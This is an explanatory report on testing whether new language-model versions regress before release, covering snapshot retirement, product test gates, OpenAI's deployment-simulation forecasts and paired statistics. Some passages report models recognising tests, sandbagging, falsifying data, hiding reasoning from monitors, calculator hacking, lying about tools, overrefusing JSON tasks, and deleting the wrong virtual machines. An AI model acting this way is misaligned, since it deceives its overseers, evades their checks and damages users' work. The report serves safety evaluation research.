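Neither method works as designed on GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI's *Changelog* lists it as supporting neither log probabilities nor a custom temperature.

### Pinned snapshots and their expiry dates

Companies usually guard against model changes by pinning their product to a dated snapshot, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, and avoiding names that the supplier can switch to a different model. OpenAI's "chat-latest", for example, refers to the model used in ChatGPT, and OpenAI switched it to a different model in June, August and October 2026. OpenAI recommends other models for products.

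The software around a model can change even when the model's name stays the same. On September 25, three days after launching GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug in how it encoded images for them and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. Any image tests a company had finished in those three days used the old encoding.

Snapshots also expire. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, three months for specialized variants, and sometimes only two weeks for previews. The August 2025 snapshot of GPT-5 shuts down on December 11, 2026, after 16 months. On October 14, OpenAI gave notice that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down on January 14, 2027. Those three months seem to fall short of its six-month minimum. The policy allows faster retirement for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI gave no such reason in the notice.

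A company that has fine-tuned GPT-4.1 is worse off, because its fine-tuned version retires with the base model. OpenAI will also stop accepting new self-serve fine-tuning jobs on January 6, eight days before the shutdown, so the company can't use that service afterward to repeat the training on a newer OpenAI model.

The recommended replacement can also change during the notice period. *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, lists GPT-5.5 as the replacement for GPT-5, but by November OpenAI was recommending GPT-6.1 Sol. A company that had spent the summer testing GPT-5.5 might have to start again. In the same thread, a customer asked whether the undated name gpt-5-mini would still work after its dated snapshot shut down, and what it would then point to. OpenAI's November list shows both shutting down on the same day.

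During the notice period a company can send the same requests to both models, as OpenAI advises. After the shutdown it has only its records of what the old model did. Zhou recommends a frozen set of important test cases, which the company reruns whenever the supplier, model version, prompt template, retrieval method or document collection changes. To make a fair comparison later, it needs to save the following for each run:

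- the exact model name, the time and the settings
- the system prompt, tool definitions and retrieved documents
- every answer in full, including repeated answers to the same question
- the grading rules and the version of any judge model

If one of these is missing, it could be the cause of a difference that the company attributes to the model. The company should also keep the records on its own systems. OpenAI set November 30, 2026 as the closing date for both its evaluation platform and its prompt storage service.

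### Tests written for one product

A company can't learn from a supplier's system card whether a new model will still return invoices in the format its accounting software reads. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) suggest that the company write such requirements into a "production contract", group its tests by type of risk, and set a separate threshold for each group. In their example, a coding assistant's database code must pass more than 95% of tests, all its JSON (a common data format) must follow the required layout, and its code must have no security violations. The separate thresholds serve the same purpose as the subgroup results that Mitchell and colleagues wanted in model cards.

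Chishti and colleagues tested seven Claude models with 25 programming prompts, running each three to five times by hand through Claude's website. Login and database functions mostly kept working from one model to the next, but JSON tasks did not. Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript when it should have written Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra metadata. Three models returned empty JSON, citing security concerns, for a prompt that the older Haiku 3.5 completed. Any of these failures could stop a product from working, much as GPT-4's added quotation marks did in 2023. But the paper gives examples without failure rates, and some of its comparisons are between a small model and a large one, which is not an ordinary update.

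Their most striking example is a database function that passed every test with Sonnet 4 and failed one the next day. Chishti and colleagues suspected an unannounced change to Anthropic's infrastructure, but chance is at least as likely, since they also saw identical prompts pass in one run and fail in another. If a model fails a test 20% of the time, it will pass five runs on one day and fail at least one of five the next day about 22% of the time, even if nothing has changed, so one such case among 25 prompts is weak evidence of a change.

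A newer model can also do worse than an older one when given a prompt written for the older one. In *LLM Readiness Harness*, GPT-5.2 scored 0.387 on finance questions for faithfulness, which measures how closely an answer sticks to the retrieved documents, while the older and smaller GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.777. GPT-5.2's slowest answers also took more than twice as long as GPT-4.1 mini's. *LLM Readiness Harness* suggests that GPT-5.2 paraphrased more and that nobody had adapted the prompt to it. No human checked the scores, so part of the gap may exist because the automatic grader marks down paraphrases. A company would still want to know about a gap this large before switching models.

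### Planting a fault to test the gate

If a gate has never stopped a release, the product may be good or the gate may not work. One way to find out is to break the product on purpose. *LLM Readiness Harness* reports such a test on a support-ticket product, using GPT-4.1 and 60 tickets from each of two datasets. Removing key safety rules from the prompt reduced policy compliance to zero, and the gate failed the product on both datasets.

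The result confirms that the gate was connected to the right measurements, but it is poor evidence that the gate would catch a subtle regression. Anyone who read a few of the answers would have noticed this regression.

A milder change, which altered how the model sorted tickets, looks like a better test of the gate. Compliance fell by eight percentage points on one dataset and two on the other, and the gate rejected this version on both. With 60 tickets, a two-point drop is about one ticket. The original prompt's compliance varied between 94% and 96.5% across three different samples of 200 tickets from the second dataset, so a gate this sensitive might also reject an unchanged product. *LLM Readiness Harness* doesn't report a run of the unchanged product to check this.

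A good planted-fault test therefore needs faults of several sizes, and some runs with no fault. The French team's TinyChange benchmark is built this way, with 58 altered copies of a model. Some are fine-tuned for between one and 512 steps, and others have different amounts of random noise added. Chauvin and colleagues used it to test how well different methods could tell altered copies from the original, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A method using log probabilities scored 0.915. A 100-question algebra test scored 0.878 but would cost $332 a year to run hourly. TinyChange measures whether a method detects a change, harmful or not. A product team could adapt the idea by weakening one safety rule in its prompt, then several, then all of them, and recording at which point the gate first triggers.

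### Thirty-eight runs in four weeks

Maiorano followed the gate for the marketing assistant through 38 test runs and more than 20 internal releases. The gate rejected the first two runs and approved the other 36. In both rejected runs, only half of the answers that needed a source cited one, against a target of 80%. Both runs would have passed ordinary software tests. No run fell into the middle band that calls for an engineer's review.

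Maiorano also reports that no approved build led to a rollback later in the four weeks. This mostly means that the gate kept approving builds, because the product had no outside customers yet and "rollback" was one of the gate's own verdicts. Even if none of the 20 releases failed, that result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 14%.

The safety pass rate stayed between 96% and 100%, above the 95% bar, so removing the safety measure from the gate would not have changed any decision. The rate changed only when the set of tests changed. All nine runs with 59 tests scored 97%, all eight with 106 tests scored 96%, and runs of every other suite size also matched each other. Either more than 20 releases had no effect on safety, or the tests could not detect their effects.

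The gate's verdicts also matched human judgement poorly. Two people graded 60 of the answers without seeing the verdicts. One agreed with the gate on 67% of them, and the other on 63%, which was no better than chance. Many of the disagreements were probably over answers that the gate had failed only for being slow. More worrying, a judge model rejected nine of 40 answers that the gate had passed, for faults such as invented product features.

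The suite grew from 59 to 133 tests as the team found new problems. Adding tests was sensible, and each took only about six seconds to run, but a falling score could then mean either a worse product or harder questions. Zhou's frozen set avoids this ambiguity if the company reports its results separately from those of the new tests.

### When evidence is missing

Tests sometimes produce no result because the supplier's API times out, a log lacks the documents the model was given, or a judge model returns something that isn't a score. *LLM Readiness Harness* flags the missing measures and averages the rest. Under its "risk-first" weights, faithfulness counts for 20% of the total. A hypothetical product that scores 0.4 on faithfulness and 0.9 on everything else would get 0.80 overall, but it would get 0.90 if the faithfulness test crashed.

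*AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter rule, which an IT consulting firm uses to assess clients' systems that answer questions from company documents. Each test case ends in one of four outcomes: promote, manual review, block or not evaluable. A single blocked case blocks the release. If some cases lack evidence, the release goes to a person, and if all do, the run is "not evaluable". A malformed score is never treated as a zero or a pass. Missing evidence therefore can't lead to automatic approval, though a reviewer could still approve the release without checking it carefully.

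The same rule applies to the judge model, which often also comes from another firm that can change it without notice. Zeloni and colleagues let a judge block releases only after the company has compared the judge's verdicts with human labels, using at least 100 cases for a serious check. The approval covers one exact combination of judge model, instructions and threshold, so the company must repeat the comparison if any of them changes.

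### How small a regression these gates can catch

When the evidence is complete, AGO estimates the probability that the candidate's true pass rate is more than three percentage points below the baseline's. It blocks the release if that probability is at least 80%. In its stricter setting, it sends the release to human review starting at 40%.

Zeloni and colleagues tested the rule on simulated results, with 1,000 trials for each case. The baseline passed about 86.5% of items, and the candidate was five points worse, the same, or five points better. They compared AGO's stricter setting with a simple rule that promotes any candidate whose score is no more than three points lower:

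| Test items | Worse candidate promoted, simple rule | Worse candidate promoted, AGO | Unchanged candidate held back, AGO | Better candidate promoted, AGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41.8% | 33.0% | 48.6% | 71.5% |
| 50 | 38.1% | 34.5% | 39.3% | 85.1% |
| 100 | 38.4% | 29.9% | 30.0% | 95.9% |
| 200 | 29.3% | 22.2% | 23.8% | 99.4% |

AGO did better than the simple rule at every size, but even with 200 items it promoted more than a fifth of the worse candidates. It also held back almost a quarter of the unchanged ones. Its default setting, which triggers review only from 50%, sometimes promoted more of the worse candidates than the simple rule.

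A five-point drop raises the failure rate from 13.5% to 18.5%, so users encounter over a third more failures. The simple rule would need about 1,800 items to let through only 5% of candidates with such a drop. Chishti and colleagues used 25 prompts, *LLM Readiness Harness* used 60 tickets per dataset, and Maiorano used at most 133 tests. Gates this small can catch a collapse, such as answers that stop citing sources, but will often miss a moderate decline. The simulation tested only the statistical rule, and Zeloni and colleagues give no figures on how often AGO has caught a bad release at a client.

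### What these companies need from a supplier

Better information from the supplier could make up for some of this weakness. Chishti and colleagues point out that a company that sees its product behave differently usually can't tell whether the cause is new weights, a new safety policy, a change to the servers or ordinary randomness. Some suppliers already provide part of what it needs:

| What the company needs | How it would use it | Current practice |
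|---|---|---|
| Notice of every change behind a model's name, including servers and filters | Rerun its tests at the right time | OpenAI announced its image fix; Lambda and Nebius would not discuss suspected changes |
| Safety results without the supplier's own system prompt | Decide which safeguards to add | Anthropic reports results with and without it |
| A retirement date that software can read | Start comparing models early | OpenAI's API has an optional field for it |
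| A list of what got worse since the last version | Test those behaviours first | Rare; release notes mostly describe improvements |

The list of regressions would probably help the most. A team that can run only 200 tests can't check every area for a five-point drop. If the supplier disclosed that the new model breaks JSON formatting more often, or refuses more medical questions, the team could focus most of its tests there. The supplier has often already measured such changes in the comparison it ran before its own release.

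## June 2026: Replaying real conversations to predict how a new model will behave

GPT-5.4 gave unsafe answers to 21% of the harassment prompts in OpenAI's main safety tests. In real ChatGPT conversations, it produced harassment in about 63 of every 100,000 replies, a rate more than 300 times lower. OpenAI expected a gap because the test prompts are deliberately hard. But the gap differs between categories, so a developer can't use a single ratio to convert test scores into real rates. GPT-5.4 failed only 6.7% of the sexual-content prompts, yet in real use it produced disallowed sexual content more often than harassment, in about 110 of every 100,000 replies.

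These figures come from *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study of deployment simulation by OpenAI researchers. They had new models respond to users' past conversations with older models and counted how often the new models misbehaved. They wanted to forecast how often each problem would occur after release, using conversations that the new model was unlikely to recognise as a test.

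### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. It makes every release gate less reliable, because a model that behaves well only when it notices a test could pass the gate and then behave differently with users. Researchers often measure it by searching the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, for remarks about being tested.

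Models' awareness of being tested can grow during training. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, the head of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, compared an early and a late snapshot from the same training run, between which the rate of awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* also reports that GPT-5 sometimes did badly on purpose so that nobody would remove its abilities.

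*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that by March 2026, models' awareness of being tested had already influenced the results of alignment tests. Anthropic's existing tests found no misalignment in its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model, but when researchers suppressed the model's internal signal that it was in a test, the misalignment rate rose to about 8%. Suppressing the signal may disturb the model in other ways, so the true rate isn't necessarily 8%, but zero was probably too low.

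Newer models have made the problem worse. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* reports that Apollo cited evaluation awareness as a reason it could not properly assess Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo later spent three days testing a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI published the results in September. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But at its highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned being tested in 50.6% of Apollo's samples, and Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

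Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking challenges, and in some runs Astra attacked open-source projects that were not part of the task. It often considered that the environment might be fake. If it attacked only because it had correctly worked out that nobody could be harmed, the test is weaker evidence of what it would do in reality. But the institute noted that in earlier security incidents, other developers' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they overstepped.

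### How a deployment simulation works

Suppose GPT-5.4 is the candidate and GPT-5.2 the baseline. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. **Sample.** OpenAI picks user messages at random from recent conversations with GPT-5.2. It keeps each conversation up to that message and discards the rest.
2. **Regenerate.** GPT-5.4 writes the next reply, in a setting as close as possible to the live product.
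3. **Audit.** An automated system searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. **Forecast.** OpenAI adds any new kinds to its list, fixes the judge model's instructions for each one, and counts. If the judge flags 25 of 100,000 replies as hateful, the forecast is 25 per 100,000.
5. **Check.** After release, OpenAI runs the same judge, with the same instructions, on GPT-5.4's real conversations and compares the results.

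Freezing the instructions stops researchers from adjusting the measure, even unintentionally, until the forecast looks right.

The audit might have caught the sycophancy in the GPT-4o update because it doesn't depend on someone writing prompts for a failure in advance. The auditing system still has to recognise the behaviour as a failure when it appears.

The simulation ends after one reply, so it can't show how the user would have reacted. In preliminary experiments, simulating further turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. OpenAI can study reactions only after release. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a method in which reasoning models check users' responses for signs that the model has done something wrong.

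OpenAI's study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all in "Thinking" versions, which reason before answering. The judge, GPT-5 Thinking, checked for 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned content or sensitive conversations, such as hate, self-harm and emotional reliance on the model. The other nine were mostly forms of deception, such as lying about tools.

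OpenAI removed identifying details and used only conversations from people who allow it to use their data to improve models. It left out Temporary Chats, business accounts, API traffic and conversations with file attachments. The forecasts therefore cover only part of how people use the model, and someone planning a crime may well prefer one of the excluded settings.

### Better forecasts of large changes

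Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's hard prompts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, across nine categories of disallowed content. In 13 cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%), and the hard prompts did so in seven (54%).

The difference is smaller than those percentages suggest. Three of the hard prompts' six misses were ties on extremism, where every model got a perfect score. That saturation is a weakness of the test, since the actual rate of extremist content did change. But in the other ten cases, the simulation was right nine times and the hard prompts seven. With small changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the hard prompts in 16.

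A simulation also produces a rate directly, which a hard-prompt score does not. To forecast GPT-5.4's rates from its hard-prompt scores, the researchers had to fit a line for each category, on a logarithmic scale, between three earlier models' scores and their real rates. This method can be badly wrong when a score is close to perfect. GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe answers to the hard prompts about non-violent crime, so the line predicted 0.7 violations per 100,000 replies. The real rate was 11.4, and the simulation had forecast 12.0. The simulation's forecast was closer in six of nine categories.

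OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the forecasts. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, that means a forecast of 15 or about 6.7 in 100,000. This is accurate enough to tell a common problem from a rare one, but too rough to show whether a problem has grown by 20%.

### No better overall than assuming nothing changes

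A developer could also forecast misbehavior rates without running anything, by assuming the candidate will misbehave exactly as often as the baseline. The simulation was not clearly more accurate than this assumption. It was closer in 11 of GPT-5.4's 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse.

Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how probable it made the number of failures that actually occurred. If the forecast rate is p, and the judge flags K of N real replies, the score is

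−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

and lower is better. They then tested whether the simulation's average advantage could be chance. The p-value was 0.66, which means that if the simulation had no real advantage, a result at least this good for it would turn up about two-thirds of the time.

The rates for six categories, per 100,000 replies, show how uneven the forecasts were:

| Category | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
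|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools was excellent, and OpenAI could have known before release that this behaviour would triple. The forecast for fabricated facts was badly wrong, because it predicted that a common problem would halve when it actually got worse. The scoring formula gives most weight to common behaviours, so these two categories largely determine the overall result. The simulation would have been ahead on average if fabricated facts were excluded, and much further behind if lying about tools were excluded.

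The simulation's median error of 1.5 is less impressive given that reusing GPT-5.2's real rates for GPT-5.4 would have produced about the same median error. The two sets of predictions also correlate about equally well with the outcomes (0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the old rates, on a logarithmic scale), mainly because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others.

The researchers point out that the simulation was more accurate than the old rates in eight of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by at least 1.5 times, compared with three of the other nine. This is a point in its favour, because developers most need to know about large changes. But a developer learns which rates have changed only after release, and beforehand has only the forecast. The simulation predicted that six categories would change from GPT-5.2's real rates by roughly a factor of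 two or more, and it got the direction right for four. It gave no warning that emotional reliance would more than double.

The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reported the 92% figure but left out the comparison with unchanged rates, which a developer also needs when deciding whether to rely on the method.

### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 had learned to use its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. OpenAI calls this calculator hacking and considers it a form of reward hacking, in which a model scores well in training without doing what its developers wanted. Calculator hacking was the only significant new kind of misalignment that OpenAI knew of in ChatGPT during the study period.

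Williams and colleagues found that their automated audit would have caught the behaviour before GPT-5.1's release. This is the best evidence that simulation can find a problem nobody has thought of, because no existing test covered the behaviour. But it is only one success, the behaviour was fairly common, and OpenAI already knew about it when the study was done. An audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. The researchers ruled out anything more frequent than about 3 in 100,000 replies by assuming that the audit never misses a behaviour that appears at least ten times.

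The method's worst forecast was for the same behaviour, calculator hacking, in GPT-5.4. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Anyone relying on the forecast would have thought the behaviour had nearly disappeared, when it had become three times as common. The researchers accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the current system.

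### Forecasts revised after the release

The researchers publicly registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts before the model came out, so they could not quietly change them later. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20. No one on the team looked at the real outcomes until April 21. They then found and corrected two mistakes in the figures they were comparing the simulation with. One was a copying error that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the simulation look better than it was.

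The p-values at each stage were:

| Stage | Simulation against unchanged rates | Simulation against hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts registered before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Revised forecasts of April 20 | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Revised forecasts after the corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The revised forecasts are a fair test of the improved method, because the team made them without seeing the outcomes. But OpenAI could not have used them to decide whether to release GPT-5.4, and the forecasts it had at the time were not significantly better than either alternative. The final p-value of 0.047 against the hard prompts is weaker evidence than it looks, because the team made the corrections after seeing the results. The researchers themselves say it should not count as confirmation, and they deserve credit for publishing all three stages.

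### Two sources of error

A forecast can fail because the simulation differs from the live product, or because people's conversations change between one model and the next. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. If the simulation were perfectly realistic, this should give the real rate, apart from chance. The total error is then a product of two ratios:

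forecast / real rate = (rate on GPT-5.2's conversations / rate on GPT-5.4's conversations) × (rate on GPT-5.4's conversations / real rate)

Both rates in the first ratio are simulated with GPT-5.4, so that ratio measures the effect of using older conversations. The second ratio measures the effect of an unrealistic simulation. The two errors can cancel. If older conversations halved the rate and the simulation doubled it, the forecast would be exactly right by luck.

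Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. With a perfectly realistic simulation, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5 times instead of 21 times. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between the software they used to generate the replies and the software that serves ChatGPT's users, which they have since fixed. This is encouraging because a developer can improve its own software but can't control what people will ask.

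Conversations also change while a model is in use. For the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than it changed when a new model arrived. OpenAI's edits to the system prompt may explain some of this variation. The researchers sampled from a long period to get variety, but later concluded that the most recent conversations might have been a better choice.

### Evaluation awareness in the simulation

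To find out whether the simulation looked like a test, the researchers took conversations and task records from GPT-5.2. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each came from real use or an evaluation. They also searched GPT-5.2's chain of thought for remarks about alignment testing, and for metagaming, which is any reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the model. Some of the results were:

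| | Real use | Simulation | Tests for scheming | SWE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as an evaluation when asked | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99% | 100% |
| Mentioned being tested for alignment | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% | 0% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.87% | 29.06% |

Tests for scheming check whether a model secretly works against its instructions. SWE-Bench is a public programming test. The model often recognised tests by their format, such as an exam-style question or a request to create a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

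This is strong evidence that replayed conversations are less recognisable than artificial tests. The comparison left out OpenAI's own hard prompts, which also come from real conversations, so it doesn't show that replayed conversations are less recognisable than those. The forecast could still be too low if the 5% of conversations that seem like tests include most of those in which the model might misbehave.

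### Simulating tools

Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat. An agent may read files, run programs and send messages hundreds of times in one task, and the files and services it used may have changed since then. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore used another language model to invent the response to each tool call. They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's programming agent. They gave the simulating model several aids:

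- the original conversation, so that it could repeat the real response to an identical request
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands
- a database of past tool calls and responses
- read-only access to network services

A judge model then saw a real and a simulated version of the same work and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, almost exactly the 50% expected from guessing. A more capable judge might still notice differences. In later tests of newer models, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, it picked the simulated version about 42% of the time.

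### Forecasts in OpenAI's system cards

OpenAI had started using the method before it published the study. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), from April, called the method "still experimental" and warned of sometimes significant biases. OpenAI also suspected that removing personal details from conversations to protect privacy had caused the judge to wrongly flag some facts as fabricated.

Two months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) compared a simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol with a simulation of GPT-5.5, instead of with GPT-5.5's real rates. This is a sensible improvement because the comparison is still right if the simulation misses half of all violations for both models. It goes wrong only when the simulation is less realistic for one model than for the other.

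OpenAI forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and that bad responses on mental health would fall by about 40%. It judged that the rise still met its safety standard, but did not say what rate would have failed. The test it used to flag these changes allowed a 10% chance of a false alarm in each category, so it would flag about one category in ten even if nothing had changed.

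The simulation also showed no calculator hacking in GPT-5.6 Sol. That is only mildly reassuring given the 21-fold error for GPT-5.4, although the simulation had since become more accurate. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's own ChatGPT conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misalignment.

The method depends on comparing forecasts with real rates after release, but OpenAI could not do this fairly for GPT-5.5 because it had changed its simulation so much since April. It promised to make this check a priority in future. If a developer keeps improving its simulation without rerunning the old version, nobody can tell how good its published forecasts were.

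One forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol was accurate. In simulations of Codex work inside OpenAI, seriously unwanted actions were more common with this model than with GPT-5.5, and monitoring of its real internal use showed an increase of similar size. In one real case, a user asked the model to delete three virtual machines. It couldn't find them, so it picked three others and deleted work on those. OpenAI still released the model to selected partners because such cases were rare, but advised people to supervise it during long programming tasks.

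For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol continue 54,218 past Codex tasks. The judge flagged 34 of Astra's attempts and 73 of Sol's as seriously misaligned, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. However, Astra's chain of thought showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original work, which several models had produced. When OpenAI repeated the comparison using only tasks where neither model had mentioned being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags.

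That check helps only if Astra writes down its suspicions. The judge relied on the chain of thought to identify misalignment, and OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. Some of the drop in flags could therefore be because Astra's misbehaviour was harder to see. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues more broadly that OpenAI was not justified in treating some of Astra's apparently better behaviour as good news when it might be a warning sign.

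### Rare and severe harms

OpenAI says its simulations can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 replies would contain one case on average, and about 37% of such samples would contain none. By the 3/n rule, a sample of that size with no cases rules out only rates above about 1 in 67,000. On a hypothetical service that sends 100 million replies a day, a failure that occurs in 1 in 400,000 replies, half of OpenAI's limit, would still happen about 250 times a day.

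That may be acceptable for minor faults, but not for help with a biological weapon. A random sample of ordinary conversations will contain few or no serious attempts to get such help. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million has about a 10% chance of including it. Targeted tests and red teaming are much more efficient because every prompt is dangerous. They can't show how often the danger will arise, but for the worst harms a developer mainly needs to know whether the model will help at all.

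Old conversations also can't include requests that people will make only once a model can do something new. If GPT-5.6 could not break into a well-defended system, its users had little reason to spend hours trying. A simulation based on their conversations would be of little use for predicting what the same people might attempt with Astra.

A developer could lower the limit by sampling risky conversations more heavily. Suppose a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, and a filter can pick out the riskiest 0.1% of conversations, including every failure. In that group the failure occurs once in 10,000 conversations, often enough to measure. The developer can then divide the result by 1,000 to get the overall rate. Williams and colleagues suggest this kind of sampling as future work. OpenAI has since described LASER, a tool that combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to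 find the conversations most worth evaluating. The filter may miss failures that nobody expected, so the developer still needs to sample some of the remaining conversations.

### What outsiders can do without user data

Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's users' conversations, so they can't repeat its main study, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. The people in it agreed to have their chats published in exchange for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with three GPT-5-series models. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would do better in a category, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

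That is a fairly good result for such old material. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) report in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that about two-thirds of the conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% are only a greeting. They also found that GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat conversations at about the rate seen in real use, although the collection predates the behaviour. An outside group with early access to GPT-5.1 could therefore have found the problem before users did.

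Individual forecasts can still be far off. Sheahan and Carroll needed a margin of about a factor of 11 in either direction to cover 95% of them. For six categories linked to tools and longer tasks, such as claiming to have finished work, errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. WildChat has few conversations of that kind.

Outsiders usually can't see a model's full chain of thought either. Hiding it from the judge raised the average error for misalignment only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. But the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, where the judge needs to know how sure the model was.

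Researchers can also use WildChat to compare models from different companies on the same conversations. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 conversations to 15 models from four developers and used GPT-5.4 Thinking to classify each reply as misaligned or not. Eleven of the models also had results from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order. The close match is surprising because Petri tests for severe misbehaviour in invented scenarios. Both methods may simply be measuring how often a model makes ordinary mistakes.

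An OpenAI judge might also favour OpenAI's models. Replacing the judge with o3 barely changed the ranking, but o3 is an OpenAI model too. An outside group should use judges from several companies and have people check a sample of their verdicts. Another approach is to write artificial tests that look real. Ivanov, an independent researcher, reports building LURE, a set of tests for scheming that models could not tell from real use. Such tests can put a model in dangerous situations that WildChat doesn't contain, though they can't show how often those situations occur.

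## Summer and autumn 2026: Deciding whether an update is less safe than the model it replaces

Once the candidate and the baseline have answered the same test items, the developer has to decide whether a difference between their scores is a real regression. If the baseline scores 96.0% and the candidate 94.2%, the candidate may be less safe, or the difference may be due to chance. In August 2026 OpenAI released a model despite a statistically significant drop on a self-harm test, and in September Anthropic released one that had got worse in several areas. Some mostly simple statistics make both decisions easier to judge.

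### Counting the answers that changed

Because both models answer the same items, the developer can compare them item by item. Here is a safety test with 500 items (the numbers are invented):

| | Candidate safe | Candidate unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline safe | 466 | 14 | 480 |
| Baseline unsafe | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 471 | 29 | 500 |

The 481 items on which the models agree can't show which of them is safer. That leaves 14 items that the candidate newly fails, called b, and five that it newly passes, called c. (Dividing b by all 500 items gives the negative flip rate, 2.8%.) If the two models were equally safe, each changed answer would be as likely to have changed one way as the other, like a coin toss. The exact McNemar test gives the probability that 19 tosses would produce at least 14 heads. With n = b + c, and C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k items from n:

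p = [C(n, b) + C(n, b + 1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2ⁿ

For b = 14 and c = 5, this is 16,664 / 524,288, or about 0.032. By the usual 5% standard, the candidate is significantly worse.

This test is one-sided because it checks only for a regression. A two-sided test also checks for an improvement, which doubles the p-value to 0.064, so the result is no longer significant. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) uses two-sided tests for its safety comparisons. A one-sided test is reasonable for a release gate, since becoming safer is no reason to block a model, but the developer should choose the test before seeing the results so that it can't pick the one that gives the answer it wants.

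Pairing the items makes the test more sensitive. A test using only the two scores, 480 and 471 out of 500, would give a one-sided p-value of about 0.09. The advantage shrinks when many answers change in both directions. With 24 newly unsafe answers and 15 newly safe ones, the scores would be the same but the paired p-value would be 0.10. The AGO gate lacks this advantage because Zeloni and colleagues treat the two models' results as independent.

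If the candidate newly fails 12 items and newly passes 20, its score rises by 1.6 percentage points, and the one-sided p-value for a regression is about 0.95. A gate built on this test would release the model, even though 12 answers that used to be safe are now unsafe. If the 20 improvements concern swearing and the 12 failures are instructions for self-harm, the update has made the product more dangerous. McNemar's test gives every item the same weight, so someone has to read the 12 answers, which takes perhaps half an hour.

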